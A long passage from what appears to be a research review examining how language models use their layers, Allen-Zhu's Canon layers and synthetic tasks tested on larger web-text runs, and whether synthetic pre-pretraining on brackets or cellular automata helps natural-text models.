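If the layer-by-layer explanation is right, a problem with a longer chain should use higher layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time while the model processed the earlier part of a text, then measured how much its computations on later tokens changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model had a large effect, but skipping one in the second half had almost none. The later layers seem to refine the model's choice of the current token without producing results that later steps use.

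They then calculated a depth score, the average layer position weighted by each layer's influence. If a model used higher layers for harder problems, the score would rise with difficulty. It stayed flat across the difficulty levels of MATH and across questions that required combining different numbers of facts, although they tested only 20 examples at each level.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) extended the search to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* One of their measures is the layer at which a model switches from mostly erasing information to mostly strengthening it. The 64-layer base model switched at layer 43 on common-sense questions and at layer 46 on GSM8K and AIME problems. A version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned for long reasoning switched at layers 42, 42 and 46 respectively. Hu and colleagues conclude that such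 models reason better because they write more, not because they compute more deeply at each token. They acknowledge that some of their other measures were unstable, and one put the effective depth of a small model on GSM8K at a single layer.

These results are weaker evidence against the layer-by-layer explanation than they appear, because both groups averaged over many tokens of an answer. An AIME problem is much harder than one from GSM8K, but most tokens in its written solution are no harder to predict. The hidden planning that Ye and colleagues describe would mostly happen at the few tokens where the model chooses its next step, and an average over the whole solution could easily miss it.

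Curth and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the whole answer is a single token. The model reads a short family story and completes a sentence about it. In one story, Stella is Kenneth's wife, Gregory is her son, Jim is Gregory's son, Adrian is Jim's brother, and Juan is Adrian's brother. The model has to complete "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's" with "grandson". This story has five links, and the test covered stories with 2 to 10. The researchers applied the model's final output step to each layer's activations, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer.

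In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the right answer began to emerge several layers earlier for shorter stories than for longer ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. In a second experiment, the researchers copied activations between stories that differed in one relationship. When the story was longer, models generally started to combine information from different sentences at lower layers, so they used more layers to do it. The number of relationships in a story is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since adding another brother usually leaves the answer unchanged. Even so, some pretrained models seem to adjust their use of depth to the problem, at least when they can't write out their steps.

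The effect became much clearer after training on the task itself. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. Models with all their weights updated solved longer stories at later layers and used more of their depth, but they lost their general ability to produce language. Models trained with LoRA on the attention weights alone kept that ability, and their answers to short and long stories emerged at about the same layer. Only the LoRA models stayed accurate on stories of 11 to 15 links, longer than any in training.

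Csordás and colleagues saw a similar contrast, though they examined only a handful of examples. Transformers trained from scratch on generated math problems used more layers for later steps of a calculation, whereas a fine-tuned Llama model mostly did not. The progression through the layers that Ye and colleagues found may be typical of networks that solve only one kind of problem. In the open models that Curth and colleagues examined, family relationships became readable only about two-thirds of the way through the layers, so a good part of the network was used for other processing.

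Depth can still be useful for math in open models. Csordás and colleagues point out that when earlier researchers removed half of a model's layers, the effect was small on MMLU but larger on math. They also compared 132 base models and found that deeper ones scored higher, even after controlling for other factors related to size. Models can need many layers for math without needing more of them for harder problems.

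### What training loss can hide

Developers often choose a model's shape by its loss, which can make extra depth look like a mistake. In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) fitted scaling laws to 30 transformers with 17 million to 7 billion weights. They estimate that a thousandfold increase in computation calls for about ten times the width but only 2.3 times the depth. At the largest scale, their 64-layer model had a loss 0.12 higher than their 32-layer model, though the deeper model also had 7% fewer weights.

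Ye and colleagues anticipated this kind of result. Because so little of ordinary training text is math, a large improvement in reasoning may barely change the average loss. Suppose 1% of the tokens are math and extra layers lower the loss on them by 0.5, a very large gain. The overall loss would fall by only 0.005, and a slightly worse fit to the other 99% would cancel that.

Experiments on natural text show that one model can reason or generalise better than another even when its loss is similar or higher. Chen and Wei's deep model did better on GSM8K than their shallow one, despite a higher training loss. Petty and colleagues compared models of different depths at points in training when their perplexity was equal, and the deeper ones generalised better. Saunshi and colleagues trained a 24-layer model with an added penalty that pushed its blocks of layers to resemble each other, as in a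 looped model. The penalty barely changed perplexity (7.38 instead of 7.40) but raised the score on word problems from 29.3% to 36.4%. A weaker penalty raised it only to 31.6% and lowered the score on the simple reasoning tests, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

Fahim and Karim's results are therefore a good guide to which shape better predicts ordinary text with a given amount of computation, but they can't establish which is better for math. Loss also doesn't show how a model uses its layers. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the later layers mattered as much as the earlier ones for predicting the next token but contributed almost nothing to predicting the tokens after it. Extra layers can lower the loss by improving the next-token prediction without helping the model reason further ahead.

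## Architecture predictions tested at larger scale

If training loss can hide a gain in reasoning, developers need another way to compare architectures. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, a co-author of both iGSM papers, proposed a set of small synthetic tasks for this purpose in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025). Part 4.2 (results from 2025, manuscript from November 2026) checks the predictions from these tasks on models trained on web text. It is the most direct published test of whether conclusions from synthetic pretraining hold for natural text, but it covers conclusions about architecture, not planning or error detection.

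### Five tasks, one skill each

iGSM combines several skills in one problem. The tasks in Part 4.1 separate them.

| Task | Skill | What the network has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Depth of reasoning | Read a list of links, such as A to C and C to F, and name the item a given number of links after another |
| Brevo | Breadth of reasoning | Read a graph of dependencies and list everything a given item depends on, inputs first |
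| Capo | Storing knowledge | Learn facts from invented biographies, each shown only 100 times |
| Mano | Using stored knowledge | Work out an expression such as (4 × 7) + (9 − 2) modulo 23, which is 12, without written steps |
| Lano | Nested structure | Write strings of symbols that obey a grammar with rules inside rules |

Brevo is close to iGSM without the English and the arithmetic. The tasks leave out chain of thought because a network that writes out its steps can make up for a weak architecture. Most of the networks had 8 or 12 layers, and the largest of these matched GPT-2 small in size. All of them trained for the same limited number of steps on a given task, so the scores show how fast an architecture learns a skill, and one with a low score might still learn it with more training.

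### What a Canon layer does

A transformer moves information between tokens only through attention, which searches all the preceding text even when a token just needs to know what came immediately before it. A Canon layer gives each token direct access to the three before it. If *h*(*t*) is the list of activations at position *t*, the layer replaces it with

*h*(*t*) + *w*₀*h*(*t*) + *w*₁*h*(*t* − 1) + *w*₂*h*(*t* − 2) + *w*₃*h*(*t* − 3).

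Each *w* is a list of learned weights, each of which multiplies one activation. Suppose an activation is 4 at the current token and was 1, 0 and 2 at the previous three, nearest first. If its weights are 0 for the current token and 0.5, 0 and 0.25 for the previous three, its new value is 4 + 0 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 5. The name comes from the musical canon, in which voices repeat a melody after a fixed delay. The full design puts these additions at four points in every transformer layer: before and inside attention, and before and inside the feed-forward block.

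Suppose a text contains A followed by B and, much later, A again. To predict that B comes next, a transformer normally uses two attention layers. One copies information about the first A to the position of B, and the next matches the new A to that copy and retrieves B. A Canon layer can do the copying, so attention only has to do the matching and retrieval.

The benefit on the synthetic tasks was much larger than this example suggests. In the harder version of Depo, an ordinary transformer failed completely on chains of 16 links, while the same network with Canon layers reached high accuracy. Allen-Zhu reports that Canon layers made reasoning two to four times deeper and 30% broader, and let a network store 10–15% more facts.

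Saving one attention layer can't explain a gain of that size. In some cases, networks with and without Canon layers learned single links at almost the same pace and differed only on longer chains. Adding Canon layers to the first block alone recovered little of the gain. Allen-Zhu therefore proposes that Canon layers speed up learning by letting corrections from harder questions reach earlier tokens more directly during training, so the lower layers learn to prepare what longer chains require. The learning curves are consistent with this explanation, but they don't show the path the corrections take.

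Part 4.1 also covers three linear models, which compress the preceding text into a fixed-size memory instead of searching it with attention. GLA, the simplest, lets old content fade as it adds new content. Gated DeltaNet compares new content with what its memory already holds and writes only the correction. Mamba2 uses a third update rule. When every network had Canon layers, the linear models stored about 40% more facts than transformers on the synthetic tasks, but transformers reasoned two to four times deeper. Canon layers also made GLA perform about as well as Gated DeltaNet.

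### Differences that vanish in small real runs

Academic groups often compare architectures on models with about 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of text. When Allen-Zhu did so, most of the predicted differences disappeared. A standard transformer scored about the same with or without Canon layers. Changing only the random seed moved scores by up to 4 percentage points on one benchmark and 9 on a test of extracting facts from documents, more than most of the differences between architectures.

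A few large differences remained. The linear models were still worse at retrieving facts from a passage, and Canon layers still improved some weak designs, such as transformers with no position encoding. But from these runs alone, it would have been reasonable to conclude that a standard transformer doesn't need Canon layers.

### Sixty-four larger runs

For Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu trained 16 transformers and 48 linear models from scratch, each with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion weights. Each model trained on a trillion tokens, except four of the smallest transformers, which trained on two trillion. The text came from Nemotron-CC, a collection of filtered web pages, some of which a language model had rephrased. Each configuration trained at its two or three best learning rates. The two models in a matched pair trained on the same data in the same order, with the same seed and schedule. Training one model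 with 8 billion weights cost roughly $100,000.

The ordinary transformers were competitive baselines. The one with 8 billion weights scored 2.5 points higher than a similar model that Nvidia had trained on the same amount of the same data. Each score in the table is the better of two results, obtained with different learning rates. The average covers 13 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, including MMLU.

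| Weights and tokens | Average without Canon | Average with Canon | MMLU without | MMLU with | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 | 67.7 | 60.6 | 62.4 | 28% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 | 63.8 | 53.2 | 56.1 | 32% |
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 | 58.9 | 44.5 | 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 | 58.7 | 45.5 | 46.8 | 37% |

The gains of 0.8 to 1.5 points are small but consistent. The Canon model scores higher in all eight matched pairs, which would have a 1 in 256 chance of happening if Canon layers made no difference and the pairs were independent. In every row, even the worse Canon run beats the better ordinary run. However, all the runs used one seed, so nobody knows how much the average would change with another.

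The last column shows how much earlier in training the Canon model reached the ordinary model's final MMLU score. At 8 billion weights, other ways of smoothing the curve or choosing the target give estimates between about 25% and 34%, so Allen-Zhu's round figure of 30% is fair. At 1.3 billion weights, the estimates range from 21% to 46%. A Canon model of that size also beat an ordinary one trained on twice as many tokens, but the extra tokens did not improve the ordinary model's average, which was 57.7 after both one trillion and two trillion tokens.

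Canon layers slow each training step, so the saving in computing time is smaller than the saving in tokens. With the original code the slowdown was about 13%, which reduces a 30% saving in tokens to about 20% in time. Newer code cuts the slowdown to 2–3%.

These runs can't show how much of the gain comes from Canon layers alone, because every large Canon transformer also applies rotary position encoding to only a quarter of the usual dimensions. That combination was chosen because the synthetic tasks had favoured it. The runs also can't show why the gain didn't appear in the smaller runs, which had both fewer tokens and less refined text.

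### Predictions against outcomes

Part 4.2 compares seven synthetic findings with the results on natural text. The table below follows that comparison, with qualifications from the detailed scores.

| Synthetic finding | 1.3 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | 1.3–8 billion weights, 1–2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Yes, in all eight pairs |
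| With Canon layers, less rotary encoding helps on texts longer than in training | Yes | Yes, but tested only as part of the combined design |
| Canon layers help GLA most, then Gated DeltaNet, then Mamba2 | Not visible | Partly |
| With Canon layers, GLA matches Gated DeltaNet and beats Mamba2 | All within noise | Yes, on the average of 13 benchmarks |
| A smaller output gate improves GLA and Gated DeltaNet | Not visible | Yes, in runs whose results are unpublished |
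| Linear models retrieve facts poorly from their input | Yes, less clearly | Yes |
| Linear models learn multi-step reasoning more slowly than transformers | All models fail | Nearly all models fail |

The results supported the retrieval prediction. In the test, a model reads five people's birth years, scattered through unrelated Wikipedia text, and must then give one of them. Without the Wikipedia text, every model scored at least 99%. With 500 tokens of it, the transformers stayed above 99% and the linear models fell to between 72% and 98%. At 2,000 tokens, no linear model exceeded 73%. Yet with Canon layers, GLA and Gated DeltaNet scored higher than the transformers on the 13-benchmark average, so that average would have been a poor guide to this weakness.

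With Canon layers, GLA's average is within 0.3 points of Gated DeltaNet's at every model size, and the two training curves almost coincide. However, Gated DeltaNet still leads by about a point on MMLU at 3 and 8 billion weights.

Part 4.2 reports that architectures benefit from Canon layers in the predicted order at every size, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. At 3 billion weights, Canon layers added 1.2 points to Mamba2's average and only 0.5 to Gated DeltaNet's, the reverse of the predicted order. Training loss agrees better with the prediction, falling most for GLA and least for Mamba2 at every size and learning rate.

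One synthetic conclusion failed outright, although it isn't among the seven. Part 4.1 states that "Adding Canon layers never hurts" linear models. In the larger runs, Mamba2 with 1.3 billion weights scored about two points lower on MMLU with Canon layers than without them, and it stayed behind throughout the second half of training.

The most dramatic synthetic finding, a large increase in reasoning depth, remains unconfirmed. The measured gains are mostly on knowledge and common sense, and none of the 13 benchmarks consists of math word problems. The closest evidence comes from BabiLong, where a model answers questions about simple events hidden in irrelevant text. Canon transformers scored 4 to 10 points higher on it, but BabiLong tests retrieval as well as reasoning, and the reduced rotary encoding may have contributed to the gain.

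The same problem affects one of the largest improvements. With 4,000 tokens of added text, the smallest transformer retrieved the right birth year 40% of the time without Canon layers and 93% with them. The question and statements can make such a prompt slightly longer than the 4,096 tokens used in training, and ordinary rotary encoding often fails beyond the training length. Much of the difference may therefore come from handling prompts slightly longer than the training length.

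The synthetic tasks provided no estimate of the 30% reduction in tokens and no indication that large models would do so badly on the simplest two-step chain. Allen-Zhu admits that the poor performance was a surprise.

### The two-hop test

Suppose Ana was born in 1962, Ben in 1987 and Carl in 2004. Dora was born in the same year as Ben, Emil in the same year as Carl, and Fay in the same year as Ana. When was Dora born? The model has to follow the link from Dora to Ben and then look up Ben's year. The prompt is about 100 tokens long, and guessing randomly among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

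After a trillion tokens of training, every model except the transformers with 8 billion weights was within 5 percentage points of chance. Those transformers scored about 50%, with or without Canon layers. A model could get the same score by following the link on a quarter of the questions and guessing on the rest (25% plus a third of 75%). With 500 tokens of unrelated text, most of their advantage over chance disappeared.

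The models could handle the format, since they answered the one-step version almost perfectly. The second step remained unreliable when Allen-Zhu tried other facts, such as cities and colleges, changed the wording, or trained hybrids of transformers and linear models.

In Part 4.1, by contrast, transformers about 80 times smaller followed chains of up to 16 links. They were trained only on such chains, including many short ones to build up from. So even much smaller transformers can learn the skill, and the larger models probably failed because ordinary web text too rarely requires it. A skill found in networks trained on synthetic data therefore can't be assumed to exist in language models generally, and this applies to tracing dependencies in iGSM too.

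The failure shows only that these models fail at two-step reasoning when they must answer at once. The prompt ends with "was born in the year of", so the model can't first write that Dora shares Ben's birth year and then look up Ben. These are also base models with no later training, and a trillion tokens is now a modest amount. Llama 3.1 8B trained on about 15 times as many, and the family stories that Curth and colleagues used suggest that it can combine several stated relationships without written steps. The two-hop generator is public, so it would be easy to run the same test on models like Llama 3.1 8B.

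Allen-Zhu concludes from the failure that developers should include reasoning examples early in pretraining rather than wait for later stages. None of the 64 runs tested this, because they all used the same text. The argument relies partly on Part 2.2's finding that fine-tuning teaches error correction poorly, and later results on open models have weakened that finding.

### Can a toy task beat a real run?

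Allen-Zhu at first treated real pretraining as the ground truth for the synthetic tasks, but later decided that "the roles turned out closer to the reverse". There is a good case for this when screening designs. The runs on 100 billion tokens did not show an improvement that later appeared in every matched pair. A synthetic run also takes only 10 to 128 GPU-hours, while a trillion-token run takes about 7,000 at 1.3 billion parameters and 40,000 at 8 billion. A laboratory could test hundreds of designs on synthetic tasks with the compute needed for one large run.

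The large runs confirmed the synthetic result about Canon layers, which is the best reason to believe it. They did not confirm the synthetic ranking of transformers above linear models on two-hop reasoning, where nearly every model is at chance. The only models above chance were transformers, as predicted, but a score of 50% that mostly disappears on longer text is weak evidence. Better training text might reveal the predicted difference, or it might show none if the ranking depends on some peculiarity of Depo.

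No one can yet tell how often synthetic predictions fail, because the two new components in the large runs, Canon layers and the smaller output gate, had both already succeeded on the synthetic tasks. To estimate the failure rate, researchers would have to choose a set of designs, including some that do badly on the synthetic tasks, publish the predicted ranking, and then train all of them on natural text. The size of an improvement is even harder to predict. A two- to fourfold increase in reasoning depth on Depo accompanied a gain of about one point on ordinary benchmarks.

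A correct ranking also doesn't show that the explanation behind it is correct. Canon layers could help natural-text models mainly by joining the pieces of words that span several tokens, rather than by speeding up the learning of long chains. Training a large model with Canon layers only in its first block would help separate these explanations, since that version recovered little of the gain on Depo. The near-tie between GLA and Gated DeltaNet suggests that Gated DeltaNet's more elaborate memory mostly supplies local mixing, but the two models could reach equal scores through different mechanisms. For the same reason, the success of Canon layers does little to support the planning probes, which concern what a trained network computes.

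### One author, few outside tests

The same researcher, Allen-Zhu, designed the tasks, made the predictions, ran the large experiments and chose which findings to compare. The main prediction did come first, appearing in Part 4.1 in May 2025, two months before the large transformers. The prediction about Gated DeltaNet is harder to date, because Allen-Zhu added those synthetic results only after NeurIPS had accepted an earlier version of the paper, and the current version already mentions preliminary results from the larger runs.

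The idea that local mixing helps predates Canon layers. Primer, a 2021 design, had already added short convolutions, the operation inside a Canon layer, to a transformer's attention and reported gains on natural text. Allen-Zhu learned of Primer after the first release. Independent work therefore supports the general idea, but the synthetic tasks deserve less credit for it because researchers had already partly discovered it without them.

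Two very large open models have since adopted similar components. Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights that Thinking Machines released in July 2026, has four short convolutions in every layer, each covering four tokens. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* gives the intuition that they handle local information and free the rest of the model for other work. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, points out that the release includes no experiment isolating their effect, so outsiders can't tell how much they contribute.

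The other is Marin 535B-A23B, which finished pretraining on 18 trillion tokens in November 2026. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) lists convolutions of the same length on the attention keys and on the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. Marin also applies rotary encoding to half the dimensions in some layers and to none in others. Its designers evidently found such components worth keeping. But neither Marin nor Inkling places the convolutions exactly where Allen-Zhu does, so even a clean gain in these models would support local mixing in general rather than that particular design.

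Other programmers have rebuilt Canon layers in tiny models. Forgather, a toolkit for training models, includes one with 4 million weights for learning simple stories. The smallest model in Part 4.2 is more than 300 times as large. No outside group appears to have repeated the matched comparison at a billion weights or more. The recipes, code and transformer weights are public, and training a pair of 1.3-billion-weight models would cost about $35,000 at the price Allen-Zhu's figures imply.

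## What one clean universe can support

Allen-Zhu's larger runs showed that some predictions about architecture from synthetic experiments hold on natural text. No comparable test exists for planning or error detection, so those findings depend on the more general argument that a clean artificial setting can reveal regularities that are hidden in messy natural data.

Allen-Zhu makes this argument with an analogy to physics, comparing synthetic tasks to frictionless planes and vacuum chambers, and the comparison of architectures on those tasks to Galileo's experiment at the tower of Pisa. In the abstract of a tutorial at ICML 2024, a major machine-learning conference, Allen-Zhu announces a search for "universal laws of all LLMs" rather than facts about one version of GPT or Llama.

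### From one network to all of them

Several things have to be true before a result about an iGSM network becomes a result about language models in general.

Natural pretraining is largely too messy to answer the question directly. Training loss can fail to show gains in reasoning, and Allen-Zhu adds that ordinary text contains too few problems of medium difficulty, so a model may learn three-step reasoning only after a long and unpredictable delay. The iGSM program avoids this by generating more short problems than long ones, which Ye and colleagues say makes training faster. These difficulties are a good reason to run controlled experiments, but they don't suggest that the results will hold elsewhere.

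For a finding to carry over, the same causes also have to be at work in both settings. An iGSM network and a large language model are both transformers trained to predict the next token, so whatever follows from those two facts alone should hold for both. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much those two facts leave open. It tested 17 open models on prompts in a small invented language. In one prompt, "big" adds the ending "or", "small" adds "il", "one" adds "um" and "many" adds "nak". The prompt then shows three combinations, including "zud-or-um" for one big zud, and the model has to produce the word for many big wugs. Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the nearest example gives "wug-or-um".

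Eight models clearly favored the right answer, six clearly favored the copy, and three fell in between. Size didn't explain the split, since the 12-billion-weight Pythia favored the copy and the 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 didn't. Architecture and objective therefore don't determine how a model uses its prompt. Training must matter a good deal, and iGSM and natural pretraining differ most in their training text.

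Finally, the things that iGSM leaves out can make the process less reliable but must not change its nature. Ye and colleagues removed common sense, varied wording, hard arithmetic and (in Part 2.1) wrong solutions. If a model that copes with all of these still plans in the same way, the idealisation works. If it decides each step as it comes, the iGSM result describes a process that this model doesn't have. The whole argument depends on this assumption, and the iGSM papers do little to support it.

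Allen-Zhu also interprets synthetic tasks differently, as a way to predict how architectures will behave once better data or reinforcement learning improves ordinary training. Under this interpretation, a mismatch with current models wouldn't refute the synthetic result, which makes the claim harder to test.

### Equations modulo 23

Davis expected the defence by idealisation and devoted the last part of his review to it. He accepts idealised experiments in principle, and cites Part 1 of the series, in which Allen-Zhu and Li trained transformers on strings of symbols from artificial grammars, as a clear example of one. He objects to the word problems, which he says most people study to learn how a system handles language and knowledge of the world. Researchers willing to ignore both could have used abstract equations modulo 23, and in his view the iGSM data amount to nothing more. He adds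 that he would not have written his long critique if the title had announced a study of "Systems of Arithmetic Constraints Computed Modulo 23".

In that form, the problem about Central High's backpacks would begin p = 17, W = 13, B = p + W. Most of the problem translates without loss, but two of the six steps match no sentence in it. Someone would have to write those two equations, whereas the iGSM network supplies them itself because it has learned which items count as backpacks. Ye and colleagues chose the design partly for this reason. Davis's title is therefore slightly too narrow, though learning a list of categories falls far short of knowing that selling milk brings in money.

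Allen-Zhu's later work comes close to what Davis suggested. Small transformers can also learn Brevo, a task in Part 4.1 that resembles iGSM without the English and the arithmetic. This suggests that the iGSM networks' ability to pick out necessary quantities depends little on the wording.

Davis is right about the label, but the label doesn't determine how widely the result applies. A large model might turn a word problem into something like a system of equations and then solve that. If so, findings about equations would apply to the second step. Qu and Gomes found signs of this sequence in Llama-3.3-70B, where the details of the story faded before the required operations appeared.

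### When an idealisation works

The law of free fall ignores air resistance. It predicts the fall of a steel ball almost perfectly but that of a feather very badly. Physicists accept this because they also have an equation for drag, which gives a tiny correction for the ball and a huge one for the feather. Without air, a feather falls as fast as anything else, as an astronaut showed on the Moon in 1971 by dropping one beside a hammer.

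The physicists' idealisation is informative because they know which omitted factors matter in a given case and can add them back to recover the real behaviour. Nobody has an equation for how much a model's planning should weaken as wording becomes more varied or as wrong solutions enter the training text. But researchers can still add the omitted factors one at a time and check how much of each finding remains.

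### Restoring the omitted factors

In their one comparison of solution formats, Ye and colleagues found that naming a quantity before calculating it, as in "Define Film Studio's Backpack as w", gave higher accuracy than starting with the calculation, so they kept that order. They report no figures. Their work on errors also depends on this order, because it needs a moment when the network has named a quantity but not yet computed it. People solving GSM8K problems often calculate first and then say what the number stands for. It is unknown whether an error signal would appear as early in that format.

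Puduppully and colleagues changed the training solutions but not the problem generator. Conciseness largely disappeared when the training solutions computed everything, but accuracy held up better. On problems with 23 operations, well beyond the training range, the network trained on lightly scrambled solutions answered 60.1% correctly, compared with 58.0% for the one trained on clean solutions. Heavier scrambling reduced accuracy to 27.8%. The network therefore doesn't need valid written steps to reach the right answer on longer problems, but it does need a fair amount of intact text.

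*Shape of Thought* (2025) tests a similar question on natural problems. It fine-tunes pretrained models on three kinds of solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems: human-written, model-written with the right answer, and model-written with the wrong answer. The paper argues that the distribution of the solutions matters more than their correctness. This fits the scrambling result in one respect, since a solution can be useful without being right. But a solution with a wrong answer may contain only one bad step, and the models had presumably trained on many sound solutions already.

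The artificial grammars of Part 1 are a second clean universe, without quantities or arithmetic. Allen-Zhu and Li found that activations there also encoded the hidden structure of the text, in this case how symbols group into larger units. Adding noise to the training strings made the networks much more robust to corrupted prompts. Similarly, networks trained on iGSM encode dependencies between quantities and benefit from training on mistakes. The agreement is encouraging because the two generators have so little in common. However, Allen-Zhu and Li also worked on the iGSM papers, and it is easier to make a network robust to errors in a prompt than to make it correct its own.

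Other results change with the universe. On the five tasks of Part 4.1, the linear model Mamba2 did very well at storing knowledge but struggled with reasoning, so a researcher who used only one task could have judged the design strong or weak depending on the task. Allen-Zhu tested several tasks in more than one version, for instance with names of one or two tokens and then with names of five to seven. Allen-Zhu also aimed to avoid tasks that test models on longer inputs than in training, because those results often vary with the random seed and the order of the training data. The iGSM tests with extra operations require longer reasoning than any training problem, and Ye and colleagues liken them to length generalisation. Their results may therefore be unstable too, which may help explain why the replication scored so much lower than the original on these tests.

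The most useful experiment of this kind puts iGSM inside ordinary pretraining. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo-2 on 210 billion tokens of mostly web text, with iGSM problems replacing 0.09% of the tokens (about 180 million). Ye and colleagues' medium network trained on roughly 200 times as many iGSM tokens and on nothing else. The retrained model solved iGSM problems much better than the ordinary OLMo-2. It also did better, by a small but statistically significant margin, on problems longer than any it had trained on. The paper includes one of its solutions, which needed 11 steps and contained no unnecessary ones.

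This restores two omitted factors, since the model had to use the same weights for everything else it learned from the web and had few examples to learn from. It still learned the skill, in a weaker form. That supports the idealisation, but only its account of what a network writes. One printed solution can't establish how often the model avoids unneeded steps, and Bordt and Pawelczyk didn't probe its activations for a plan. The problems were also still iGSM problems, with the same template and remainders. Nine other experiments, including deliberate poisoning of the data, ran in the same training run, though tests for interference between them found very little. The researchers have published software for adding such data to OLMo models, so running the necessity probe on a model of this kind would take fairly little work.

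*Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) works in the opposite direction, starting with a pattern in fine-tuned language models and using iGSM to investigate its cause. The pattern is that performance doesn't simply rise or fall with the difficulty of the training data. The researchers first familiarised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with iGSM problems, then fine-tuned it on sets of different sizes and difficulties and tested it on 50 problems at each length from 2 to 20 operations. With this approach, the pattern is already known to occur outside the synthetic setting, but it remains uncertain whether it has the same cause there.

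### Generated data before natural text

Researchers have separately studied whether training on generated data improves a natural-text model. In pre-pretraining, a model trains briefly on artificial sequences before ordinary pretraining begins. The best-known sequences consist of many types of brackets, and every bracket that opens must eventually close, as in ([]{}). In 2025 Michael Hu and colleagues reported that this stage reduced the training tokens needed by a model with a billion weights by 33%. They attributed the saving to a grammatical prior. Brackets nest much as clauses do, so a model trained on them would start with a bias toward the structure of language.

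That figure came from a single run. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) tested the method on six languages, with two tokenizers, three model sizes and three random seeds. The smallest size had 48 combinations of language, tokenizer and bracket type. The bracket stage helped with every seed in 20 combinations, hurt with every seed in 6, and helped with only some seeds in 22. If helping and hurting were equally likely, it would help with every seed in only about 6 combinations, so the effect is probably real. It was most dependable in English, where it helped with every seed in 7 of 8 combinations. But in nearly half of all combinations, a researcher who ran one seed could have reported either a gain or a loss.

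Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, found that the benefit of synthetic pretraining can also depend on how the model is initialized. They reproduced an earlier experiment in which a model with 400 million weights first trained on cellular automata, grids whose cells change according to a fixed local rule. This synthetic stage improved the model's later prediction of natural text by 5.4%, measured by perplexity. They then changed the spread of the random numbers that fill the token embeddings before training. That change alone improved the model without the synthetic stage by 9.0%, and the synthetic stage no longer gave an advantage.

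They also held total computation fixed, so every step on generated data replaced a step on natural text. Under this rule, generated data never improved predictions of natural text. It did worse even when the researchers had only 100 million tokens of natural text and had to repeat them, and it brought no gain for a model with 881 million weights trained on 50 billion tokens. Adding the synthetic stage to the full natural training helped models that had 50 or 100 million tokens of natural text, but not those that had a billion. A few benchmark scores rose at the smallest budget, but an extra stage on ordinary web text raised them about as much.

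Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They trained models with 500 million to 7 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens and scored them on ten benchmarks. They tested the three smaller sizes with four mixtures of natural text. Adding an initial training stage on interleaved brackets raised the average score by at least 0.6 points in 9 of the 12 combinations of size and mixture. At 3 billion weights on one mixture, this stage saved at least 21 billion tokens. At 7 billion weights, the average gain was 0.6 points.

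The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Stern and colleagues mainly measured how well models predict text, and Yamaguchi and colleagues claim no improvement on that measure. In 10 of the 12 pairs, the bracket models beat a control that spent the same extra steps on natural text. But that control restarted its optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights) between stages, and Stern and colleagues found that such a restart makes a natural-text control worse. The comparison may therefore overstate the benefit at equal computation. Yamaguchi and colleagues also used one initialisation throughout and mostly trained each model once. A small gain on benchmarks is plausible, but nobody has shown that bracket training beats the best training on natural text alone.

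Their work on causes matters more for what a clean universe can support. They changed only the synthetic task in training. The table shows the effects on models with 3 billion weights, averaged over the four mixtures.

| Synthetic task | Benchmark average | Grammar test | Error in recalling an earlier list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaved brackets | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| Brackets with markers for each pair | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
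| Cellular automata | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
| Removing repeated tokens | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

Cellular automata contain no nested structure, yet they helped about as much as brackets. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the useful tasks teach a model to find a particular earlier position in a text, whereas removing duplicates requires only detecting whether a token has occurred before. That would explain why the duplicates task didn't help, but it hardly explains why the task did so much harm. The grammar scores in the table also rise and fall with the benchmarks, so these four tasks can't separate the two explanations. Results across sizes and mixtures separate them better. With interleaved brackets, recall improved in all 12 pairs and by a stable margin in 7, while grammar improved by a stable margin in only one.

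They also varied the natural text. Raising the share of math from 1.3% to 17% left the gain at about 2 points, and removing all web text cut it to 0.2. On one of the four mixtures, the one used for OLMo 3, they found no gain at either 1 or 3 billion weights, and they don't know why. So the effect held under most changes, even though the explanation that came with it from the small experiments did not hold up. The same could happen to the iGSM findings. A benefit from retry data, for example, might hold widely even if the account of networks revising their internal computations turned out to be wrong.

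### A skill that stayed in its own format

Yang and colleagues mixed generated and natural text instead of training on one before the other. They continued pretraining SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion weights, on a billion tokens, 3% of them from generated documents that define word endings and contain questions about them with answers. The share of prompts on which the model wrote exactly the right form rose from about 1% to 99%. The model also learned versions of the task with arbitrary codes and with real noun endings from Southern Quechua, so it had not simply memorised a set of endings.

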